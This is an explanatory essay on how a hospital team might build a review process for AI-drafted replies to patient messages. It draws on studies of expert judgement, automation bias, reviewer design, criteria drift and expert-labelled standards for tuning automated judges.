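# Assuring the quality of a new AI capability that has no review process

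## What is missing when an AI capability has no review process?

Quality assurance for AI systems means finding out whether a system's outputs are good enough to use and noticing when they no longer are. Most trades already have some way of doing this for familiar kinds of work, such as editors at newspapers and control samples in laboratories. A new *capability*, meaning a kind of task newly given to an AI system, often has no such process. Nobody has written down what good work looks like or decided who is qualified to judge it, so the team has to build a review process from scratch, sometimes while colleagues are already asking when they can switch the system on.

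Drafting replies to patients is a good example. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, report that nearly 90% of US health systems have online portals where patients can write to their clinicians, and that clinicians now receive more messages than they can answer during working hours. Several large health systems have therefore introduced language models to draft replies, which clinicians edit and send. Suppose a hospital team has just got this working and the drafts read well, but someone asks whether they are good enough.

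Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a university news article, describes a case that shows why the question is hard. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote in about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply to the effect that she might need to adjust her diet while on the medication. The physician discarded the draft and asked whether she might be pregnant.

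To call the draft bad, somebody has to know that nausea in a 32-year-old woman raises the question of pregnancy, and somebody has to have decided that a reply fails if it skips that question. Both are needed because the draft wasn't rude and may not have been false.

### The four missing pieces

The first thing the team lacks is a definition of a good output. A *quality standard* is a written account of what makes an output acceptable or unacceptable. A *rubric* divides that standard into separate criteria that a reviewer scores one by one. Clinicians had answered portal messages for years, yet the Dartmouth researchers still had to work out what a good answer was. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) read real exchanges and held workshops with 13 physicians, nurses and triage nurses. They identified eight themes, including empathy, questions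 about symptoms, and a backup plan in case things get worse. "That took us a long time to figure out," co-author Sarah Preum told Dartmouth.

Other groups defined quality differently and reached different conclusions. Hu and colleagues found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies and no consensus on how to evaluate them. In one of these, Scott and colleagues had five urologists read ChatGPT's answers to 100 patient messages. The urologists rated the answers as accurate and intelligible overall, but considered 47% of them acceptable. Tai-Seale and colleagues measured physicians' time instead, and found that those with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer messages. A team could therefore honestly report a success, a mixed result or a failure, depending on whether it took "good" to mean accurate, acceptable or quick.

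The team also needs qualified judges, and it is not obvious who qualifies. Of the studies Hu and colleagues cover, one relied on an internist and a vascular specialist, another on 392 members of the public, and a third had medical students score empathy while a surgeon and a surgical fellow scored accuracy. Kim and colleagues asked both clinicians and lay people about AI and human replies, and the lay people's satisfaction did not always match the clinicians' ratings. The two groups may both be right, because patients can tell whether a reply reassured them but usually can't tell whether it missed something.

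The team needs to measure how far it can rely on its reviewers, because even a well-chosen clinician offers only one clinician's judgment. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared different clinicians' replies to the same messages, the replies hardly overlapped on backup plans ("if you're feeling dizzy, please call"). Some clinicians thought that such plans burden patients more than they help. A single reviewer would have passed or failed drafts based on their own view of backup plans, and the team would not have learned that other clinicians disagreed. An *agreement coefficient* measures how much reviewers agree, corrected for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *Adjudication* means settling a disagreement between reviewers, usually by handing it to a senior expert or a larger panel. The *gold set* is the set of outputs that experts have labelled under the quality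 standard, and it serves as the reference for later checks. The team uses it to check, among other things, an *automated judge*, which is an AI system that applies the quality standard to another system's outputs.

Last, a review process needs a rule for acting on the result. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guessed that physicians would benefit substantially from a draft only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. If they had to edit 75%, he thought, they might do better to write from scratch. These guesses are sensible, but nobody is obliged to act on them. A *release policy* is the written rule for who decides about release, on what evidence, and what reverses the decision. Without one, people still have to meet to work out what to do, whether the result is good or bad.

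Release does not have to happen all at once, and several of the terms in this field are names for degrees of checking:

- In a *silent trial* the system runs on real cases while its outputs affect nobody. The model drafts replies to this morning's messages, and no patient or treating clinician sees them.
- In *pre-release review* an expert checks each output before it takes effect.
- In *retrospective review* the expert checks outputs after they have taken effect.
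- In *sampling review* experts check only a share of the outputs, usually a random one.
- An *exit criterion* is the result, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before it moves to a stage with less checking.

Burdick does not foresee a time when the portal answers patients without a clinician editing the reply first. This amounts to a policy of permanent review before release, with no criterion for ending it.

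### Why software tests and benchmarks fall short

Software teams are used to testing programs such as dose calculators, where a programmer writes down an input and the number the program must return. This works because there is one right answer and the same input always gives the same output. Drafted replies meet neither condition, since a message can have several good replies and the AI can draft a different one each time.

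Seegmiller and colleagues quantified the first. They had three experts each answer the same 40 patient messages, then treated one expert's reply as a draft for another and counted what the second would have to add and delete. Starting from the other expert's reply saved only 24% of the editing. (The best AI system in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the eight themes in its instructions, saved 26%.) A test that used one clinician's reply as the answer key would therefore fail most replies by other competent clinicians. The experts overlapped far more in their themes, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is a complete match, which suggests that a standard for this task should cover what a reply does rather than how it is worded. The models in the study are now at least a year old, but their age does not affect the finding that clinicians' replies vary.

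As for the second condition, language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. Engineers often set it to zero, hoping to get the same answer every time. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide to automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, warns that outputs vary even then, for instance because of how the company serving the model batches requests. One good draft is therefore weak evidence about the next, even for the same message. The team can instead hope to learn how often drafts are acceptable, over enough messages of the kinds that patients really send.

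Programmers also like to test a system part by part and then test how the parts work together. The *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among the methods that are often hard to apply to AI, because large models can't be divided into parts that anyone can check separately. Ordinary tests don't cover the pregnancy question, but they are still useful for questions with one right answer that a few lines of code can check, such as whether a draft is under the length limit or went to the right patient's file.

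With a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score a model, somebody else has already done the defining and the judging, but for a different task. A medical exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, but a patient's message often doesn't, and the right response is to ask. In Seegmiller and colleagues' data, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special adaptation did so in 2%. A stronger model may well ask more often, but its exam score would not measure that.

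A test can fail to measure what it is supposed to measure, which is a problem of *construct validity*, or its results can fail to hold up in real conditions, which is a problem of *external validity*. Patient messaging gives some reason to worry about external validity. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, reviewers often rated the drafts as equal to or better than clinicians' replies on information and clarity. In live pilots, however, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending.

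A team that builds its own measure can make a similar mistake. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a criterion, the quality being assessed, with the metric used to quantify it. The share of a draft that clinicians edit is a reasonable metric for usefulness, but a low share could also mean that the clinicians were too tired to edit.

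Benchmarks are still useful. A model that does badly on basic medical questions should not draft replies, and a benchmark is an easy way to identify such a model. It is much harder to show with a benchmark that a model is suitable for a particular use.

### Verification and validation

Quality engineers split "is it good enough?" into two questions, whether a product meets the standard and whether that standard is the right one. NIST takes its definitions of the two checks from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management. *Verification* checks that a product meets the requirements its makers were working to, and *validation* checks that it meets the needs of its intended use.

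The nausea draft might pass verification if the quality standard asks for an accurate, clear and kind reply. But it still fails validation, because a physician using it would have had to notice the missing question without help.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) provides a larger example. It analyzes the logs of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City, who used 19.4% of the AI's drafts. The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, but 80% of the messages never received a response from anyone. A draft for one of these could have met every criterion for a good reply and still only have added to what the professionals had to read. Scoring drafts against a rubric for replies would not have revealed this problem, because the fault was in the task the team had given the system.

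The two checks also call for different people. A vendor can work from its own offices to verify a system against a specification. Validation, as NIST points out, depends on knowing the use, the context and the particular organisation's requirements, so the hospital can't leave it to the vendor.

### Where official guidance begins

Much of the official guidance available to a team in this position covers later stages of the work. The Network's best-practice document is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test other people's models. It gives good practical advice on choosing, running and debugging an evaluation, but it assumes that the evaluation already exists. The Network explicitly excluded how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, and expert assessment of whether an AI system can do specialised work at a professional level.

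That is a reasonable choice for its audience, but it leaves out most of what the hospital team lacks. Evaluators must say precisely what they want to measure, but the standard comes from elsewhere. Finding qualified judges falls under expert assessment, and deciding what a result means for release falls under interpretation. The document is most useful on reliability. It calls for checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests measuring agreement when several judges score the same outputs.

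Newer guidance starts earlier in the process. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released for comment in August, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The risk consultant Larry Marks (2026) explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that an organisation first articulates what it wants to know, then constructs the measurements, applies them, and interrogates the results. This is much closer to the hospital team's situation, but a framework meant to fit every kind of AI system cannot include requirements as specific as "ask about pregnancy", so someone at the hospital has to supply them.

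### The circle at the start

The standard is hard to write because the team needs it to judge outputs but can't write it without seeing some outputs first. A physician asked in the abstract what makes a good reply will probably say something like "accurate, clear and kind". The physician would have to see the nausea draft to come up with a criterion about missing questions.

Looking at real outputs changes reviewers' criteria, an effect called *criteria drift*. People who build standards professionally deliberately work from real outputs. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built their expert interviews around actual AI outputs instead of asking for principles alone. Even the Network, which leaves the writing of evaluations to others, notes that a rubric may need refining once early outputs are available.

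Past human work helps only partly in writing a standard, because it doesn't contain the model's typical faults. Seegmiller and colleagues could start from thousands of replies that clinicians had already sent. But the three unadapted models put treatment plans into 82% of their drafts, compared with 19% for clinicians, and nobody writing a standard from the clinicians' replies alone would have thought to guard against too much planning.

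So the team writes a rough standard, tries it on a small batch of drafts that no patient will see, revises it, and repeats the process several times. The standard, and usually the system too, end up fitted to the outputs used to develop them, so any score on those outputs will be misleadingly high. The remedy is a *held-out set* of labelled outputs, which the team keeps aside while it tunes a standard or a judge and uses only to test it. In the first round, the team has no labelled outputs to hold out, so somebody has to read the first batch of drafts.

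## Who should review the first outputs, and how should the review be run?

Experience doesn't always produce good judgement, and psychologists have spent decades working out when it does. Their findings matter here because the obvious person to read the first batch is an experienced professional.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in professional judgement, and Gary Klein for studying people, such as fire commanders, who often judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the field is regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire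 commander can learn to sense that a building is about to collapse, because there are probably early signs and the commander soon finds out whether the building falls. Nobody can learn to pick individual stocks this way, because the price already reflects any public information that would predict it.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to who judges well, and a team choosing reviewers learns more by asking candidates what they have had feedback on.

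Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that the task matters as much as the person. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good, and the thing they were judging did not change. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule.

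A new capability can fall partly or wholly outside what any expert has had feedback on. The hospital team's physicians have years of feedback on diagnosing nausea, but probably less on their written replies, because a patient who gets a poor answer may never say so. They start with no feedback on reviewing AI drafts, which go wrong in ways that colleagues' replies don't, and noticing what a fluent draft leaves out is a different task from answering the message. The team can still rely on physicians to know that nausea may mean pregnancy, but it has to create feedback on how well they write replies and review drafts.

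Older research also gives reason to doubt expert judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein report that Grove and colleagues later reviewed 136 such studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, and found that formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

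An experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests why. He had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician. Since it contained only that clinician's way of weighing the test scores, its advantage had to come from applying it consistently.

The hospital team can't replace its experts with a formula, because a formula needs a measurable outcome and a body of similar past cases. But it can bring a formula's consistency to their reviews by having them use a rubric instead of giving one overall impression. Goldfarb and colleagues likewise conclude from Meehl that expert judgement is most reliable when it has been made into an explicit procedure.

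### Choosing and calibrating reviewers

Reviewers with different backgrounds notice different faults. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and five language models wrote for judging AI answers about nutrition and maths teaching. The experts concentrated on facts and on preventing misconceptions, the lay users on usability and presentation, and the models on procedural checks. After seeing outputs, the experts and lay users added criteria in response to errors and gaps, but the models did not. A first review mostly looks for faults that nobody predicted, so it needs human reviewers. For patient messages, clinicians should judge whether a draft misses a danger, and patients should judge whether they can follow it.

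Seniority helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. But a senior title doesn't guarantee the right kind of judgement, and Goldfarb and colleagues look for people whose conclusions are regularly challenged at work. Before joining a panel, each candidate works through some cases that have already been scored and some that are ambiguous. The organisers care more about how thoroughly the candidate reasons than whether the answers match their own.

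A team starting from nothing has no scored cases, so a couple of senior clinicians have to create some. Old messages are a good source when the team knows what happened next, such as that the patient was pregnant. Going through these cases gives reviewers some of the feedback they have missed.

Often there is no outcome to check a reviewer's judgments against. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes Weiss and Shanteau's approach to this situation, which defines expertise as treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently. The team could show a reviewer the same draft twice, a week apart, and add pairs of messages that differ in one important fact, such as the patient's age. This would expose an erratic reviewer, but not one who is consistently wrong.

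### Automation bias

Even a good reviewer may judge worse with the AI's answer on the screen, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and discount evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the product.

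Newer experiments find smaller effects. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians in the summer of 2025, all with 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, so the training evidently didn't fully protect them from being misled.

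Pathologists were harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate for wrong suggestions alone is higher, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 online workers, rather than experts, check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Participants rejected fewer figures if they had to supply the correct value for each one they rejected. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate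 because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures, so a panel of sceptics would be biased towards rejection.

Automation bias may be less of a problem among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the task. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers could not tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received a chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale. But nobody planted errors in that trial, so it doesn't show what the physicians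 would have done with a bad assessment.

I expect a hospital's own clinicians would do better than online workers but still miss some errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of one remedy, in which 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which were wrong. Physicians who also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other models, scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. A new capability may not have such ratings yet, but changing the order of work doesn't require them.

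### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to pick a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers, while another saw the recommendation first. Half the recommendations were wrong.

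| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first cost little or nothing when the AI was right, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss.

A trial with physicians suggests the opposite. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The 3-point gap between the AI groups could easily be chance, but the AI-first group led by a clearer 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps.

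The two results are compatible. The AI alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so being swayed by it usually helped them, whereas Yan made his AI wrong half the time. Showing the AI's answer first may well be better when the AI is known to be good and the aim is the best answer for the patient. In a first review, nobody knows how good the AI is and the aim is to find out, so reviewers should judge each case before seeing the AI's answer.

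They don't need to write a full reply each time. A physician could read the message about nausea and note "ask about pregnancy" before opening the draft. If the draft leaves out that question, the omission is easier to spot by comparing the draft with the note than by reading the draft alone.

It may be efficient to have a person and an AI judge each output separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this scheme on ten existing datasets. The scheme beat showing people the AI's advice by 4.45 percentage points on average, partly because people followed correct advice only 34% of the time when it contradicted their own judgment.

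But when the AI was wrong, the scheme did about 12 points worse than giving advice. People tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the tie-breaker often sided with it. The scheme did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It would be a bad way to search for an AI's errors, so the AI shouldn't get a vote in a first review.

An AI asked for a second opinion may not be independent either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly separate analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

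### Scoring alone, blind and with reasons

Reviewers should score the outputs alone before discussing them. Otherwise they may adopt the most senior person's opinion, and their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right. Beck and colleagues warn that several people checking the same AI suggestion may similarly agree because it influenced them all.

It also helps to hide whether a person or an AI wrote each reply. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments in which the prestige of an author's institution swayed peer reviewers, and suggests that an "AI" label might have a similar effect. The hospital can mix clinicians' replies into the batch in the same format, much as OpenAI gave blinded graders both human and AI work in its GDPval test. This also shows how often clinicians' replies fail the same standard. If 20% of them fail, a 25% failure rate for the AI is only five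 percentage points higher.

Blinded reviewers can sometimes tell whether a person or an AI wrote an output. In an experiment by Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, health professionals correctly identified 73% of the AI's messages and 50% of the doctors', according to Hu and colleagues. With equal numbers of each, that is about 62% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. So the team should ask reviewers to guess the author after scoring, and check whether their guesses are related to their scores.

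Blinding does not stop a bad draft from influencing the person who reads it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave people human-written advice and labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, so the reviewer still needs to judge the case before reading the draft.

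Reviewers should give a short reason for each score. One reviewer might fail the nausea draft because it is too brief and another because it never asks about pregnancy. Their scores agree, but the developers would have to fix different things. In Yan's judge-first group, about 7% of answers to wrong recommendations combined the right plan with a wrong reason, and a score for the plan alone would have counted them as successes. Passes therefore need reasons as well as failures. The experiment by Beck and colleagues also suggests that reviewers will record fewer failures if only a failure requires typing.

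### Planted errors and workload

If reviewers mark no faults in a batch, the team can't tell whether the drafts were good or the reviewers weren't paying attention. It can find out by planting known errors in the drafts and checking whether the reviewers mark them.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones reviewers most need to catch. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of garbled figures and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a definition they had to understand. Misspelled drug names would make a hospital's reviewers look attentive without testing whether they notice a missing question. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. To test for omissions, the hospital could delete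 the question about pregnancy from a good reply.

Planted errors also give a rough estimate of what reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 6 of 10 planted omissions and flag 12 real ones. If the real ones are about as hard to spot, the 12 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 20 and the reviewers missed about 8. With only ten planted errors, the estimate could be well off, but it is better than assuming the reviewers missed none. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before counting results or sending anything to a patient.

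Reviewers also need enough time. In one study covered by *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, editing a draft note took 4.5 minutes on average. At that pace, 100 drafts take one reviewer seven and a half hours, not counting time to write down reasons. Time pressure didn't make pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* give in to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

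If time runs out during a first review, any unfinished item should count as unreviewed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had ten minutes to check each court case against a list of requirements. The website marked any unfinished item as satisfied, which may be fine in an experiment.

I know of no good evidence for a particular daily limit on reviewing. The team can spread planted errors through the day and stop the session when reviewers start missing more of them.

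### Independence and cost

The developers know the system best and will want to take part in the review, but they also want the system to pass. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts. Goldfarb and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because their company, Forum AI, builds independent evaluations, but the argument is sound.

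Complete outsiders, by contrast, don't know the hospital's patients or what its nurses do with a message. A sensible compromise is to use clinicians from the same hospital who did not build the system and don't report to anyone who did. Developers can explain how it works and fix what the reviewers find, but they shouldn't choose which drafts count or settle disputed scores. Professional bodies may also have views, as Utah's medical board did when it complained about AI prescription renewals in the state.

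All this takes time that clinicians could spend with patients, and Szymanski and colleagues note that cost often keeps experts out of evaluations. To save time and money, experts can judge only what requires their expertise and leave the rest to code and patients. I would cut the number of drafts they review before cutting the time they spend on each, because a hurried expert costs nearly as much as a careful one and finds fewer problems.

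### One accountable expert or a panel

Some teams prefer to appoint one trusted expert to decide what is good. This is fast, it produces a coherent standard, and everyone knows whom to ask when a draft turns out badly. A single reviewer is also accountable, whereas a panel can divide responsibility so much that nobody feels it. Accountability may improve the reviewing, since automation bias appears to vary with it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

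A second reviewer isn't always an improvement. In the tie-breaking scheme that Berger and colleagues studied, strong judges did 5.6 points better with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, but 2.9 points worse with a weak tie-breaker.

If only one expert reviews the outputs, the team can't see where that expert's judgment is unusual, as happened with backup plans. This seems to me a decisive reason to use more than one expert for the first batch, because much of the purpose of that review is to find where experts disagree.

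The team can still have one accountable person. Two or three clinicians score every draft independently, and a named senior clinician reads the drafts they disagree on, makes the final decision, and signs the result. Goldfarb and colleagues use a similar process, but they send the deepest disagreements to a larger group and use a majority vote if that group can't agree. Three reviewers who each spend 4.5 minutes per draft need 22.5 hours in total for 100 drafts, plus the senior clinician's time. A hospital that can't spare those hours should have three people review 40 drafts rather than one person review 120.

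## How do experts' judgements become a written standard?

After the first review, the hospital team has drafts with scores, reasons, and a senior clinician's rulings on the disputed ones. These verdicts apply only to the drafts already reviewed. A written standard should let a different reviewer judge a new draft and reach the same decision, so someone has to work out the general rule behind each verdict. This is difficult because reviewers change their rules as they read.

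### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They recruited nine people who build software with language models and gave them an AI that picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to design checks for its outputs. They could write their own criteria, have GPT-4 suggest some, or grade a few outputs first.

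Participants' criteria changed in two ways. They wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

Grading also revealed that people meant different things by the same words. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one participant. Everyone wanted outputs without hashtags, but if a tweet said "#Nike", a second participant wanted the AI to leave Nike out altogether, while a third wanted Nike listed without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the third participant's grades.

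Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would stop changing if people graded for longer, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and a system in use keeps producing new outputs. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes and then regrade the earlier work. Their study was small, and its participants were software developers, so it is weak evidence of how a physician's criteria would change.

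Szymanski and colleagues compared criteria for judging AI answers from experts, lay users and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers. For each of three requests, they spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then about 15 minutes revising them after reading three AI answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable until they had read some answers, and then they wrote an average of 4.2. One dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling because an answer had recommended them.

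### Learning or overfitting

Some of this drift is learning, but Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some of it is *overfitting*. A machine-learning model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. After the experts, lay users and models read the same three answers, their requirements began to include features that those answers happened to have, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. These may be good features, but the experts had rarely asked for them beforehand.

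Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend collecting experts' criteria before showing them any outputs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further in *RubricBench*, a set of test cases for AI judges. Their annotators wrote each rubric from the user's request alone and never saw the answers it would apply to. But the two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study who graded outputs first were glad they had, and a participant who had not done so said, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

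The hospital can write criteria both before and after seeing the AI's drafts. Its clinicians already note what a reply needs before they open the draft, so the AI's writing doesn't influence those criteria. They can then read the drafts to find what their notes missed. If the team records which criteria came from which step, it can recheck the later ones for the AI's influence.

A good test of any change to the standard is whether the clinicians would have agreed to it on the first day if somebody had thought of it. They would clearly have agreed to a rule about asking whether the patient might be pregnant. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more suspicious, since the reason may be that the AI keeps failing. Sometimes, though, the original rule was too strict. Clinicians' own replies should then fail it too, and the team can check this if it mixed some into the batch.

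### From interviews to a fixed standard

Goldfarb and colleagues describe the whole process of turning experts' opinions into a fixed standard. They start by interviewing senior people, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, and have done several hundred hours of these interviews. The interviewers ask what prompted the expert's verdict on an AI output, how the output compares with others, and what would have changed the expert's mind. The last question is especially useful. If a physician says the nausea draft would have been fine for a 70-year-old man, the interviewer learns that the rule depends on whether the patient could be pregnant.

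Experts from different professions reasoned in a similar order. They decided what kind of response the request called for, looked at how the AI handled the request's assumptions, checked for quality by the standards of their own field, and then judged the response as a whole. A small in-house group turns the interview transcripts into draft standards, each with a rating scale and space for reasons. The group revises the drafts against examples until outside experts can apply them consistently.

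A second group of experts, most of whom did not help write the standards, then labels a varied set of outputs to make the gold set. Using new people is important because those who wrote a rule know what they meant by it, so their agreement is a poor test of its wording. The organisers have each disagreement settled and also look for patterns. If raters keep disagreeing about the same rule, its definition or scale is probably at fault, and the organisers rewrite it.

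The standard is then fixed. Engineers adjust the automated judge until it reproduces the experts' labels as well as it can, but they may not change the standard to suit the judge. Otherwise, they could improve the judge's score by removing from the standard whatever the judge got wrong.

### How the method did on news

Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI answers about news and politics. To assess source quality, raters sorted each cited source into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. They also flagged outlets under state control. The flag applies to RT and Xinhua but not to the BBC or NPR, which make their own editorial decisions even though they receive public money.

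Neutrality was harder to define. The experts settled on a flowchart that begins with the kind of request the user made. If the user asks for the case for one side, writing it counts as neutral, but refusing doesn't. If the question contains a false premise, the AI has to correct it without overcorrecting. Each rule has a name and examples that pass and fail. Answers that failed on neutrality also received a label for political lean: left, right, or neither.

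For each standard, two experts labelled the items independently. The organisers wanted the experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, to be at least 0.67. For the judge, their target was an F1 score of 0.70. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge is usually right when it applies a label and also finds most of the items that should have it.

| Label | Items for tuning the judge | Held-out items | Experts' agreement on held-out items | Judge's F1 on held-out items |
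|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | about 230 | about 150 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control | about 230 | about 150 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | about 100 | about 160 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | about 60 | about 100 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The result for source type is solid. State control passes the threshold narrowly, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.52 to 0.83) because few of the held-out sources were state-controlled. Political lean misses the threshold. Goldfarb and colleagues call this promising and say they are still revising the protocol. They also report that a judge for political lean beats its target, but that score is hard to interpret because it measures how well the judge reproduces labels that the experts could not yet apply consistently enough.

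They also tested whether a capable AI could build a judge of source quality without the experts. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built one from a short description of the task and some examples, with one round of revision and no expert labels. The judge built with expert guidance agreed with the experts about which sources were bad at 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, another agreement coefficient. Codex's judge scored 0.30 and Claude Code's scored 0.03, which is about what guessing would achieve. The guided judge did much less well at rating the sourcing of a whole answer, where its ratings had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts', though the other two did worse, at 0.16 and 0.14.

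This comparison is weaker than it looks. The experts had decided what made a source bad, such as being commercial content, but nobody told the unguided agents. A human newcomer might have done badly too. The result shows that the experts' standard is hard to guess, which is a good reason to write it down, but it doesn't show that the standard is correct. It also doesn't separate the effect of the written standard from that of repeated tuning against expert labels, which only the guided judge received. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to investigate this. Their company stands to gain if customers believe AI can't do the job without expert guidance.

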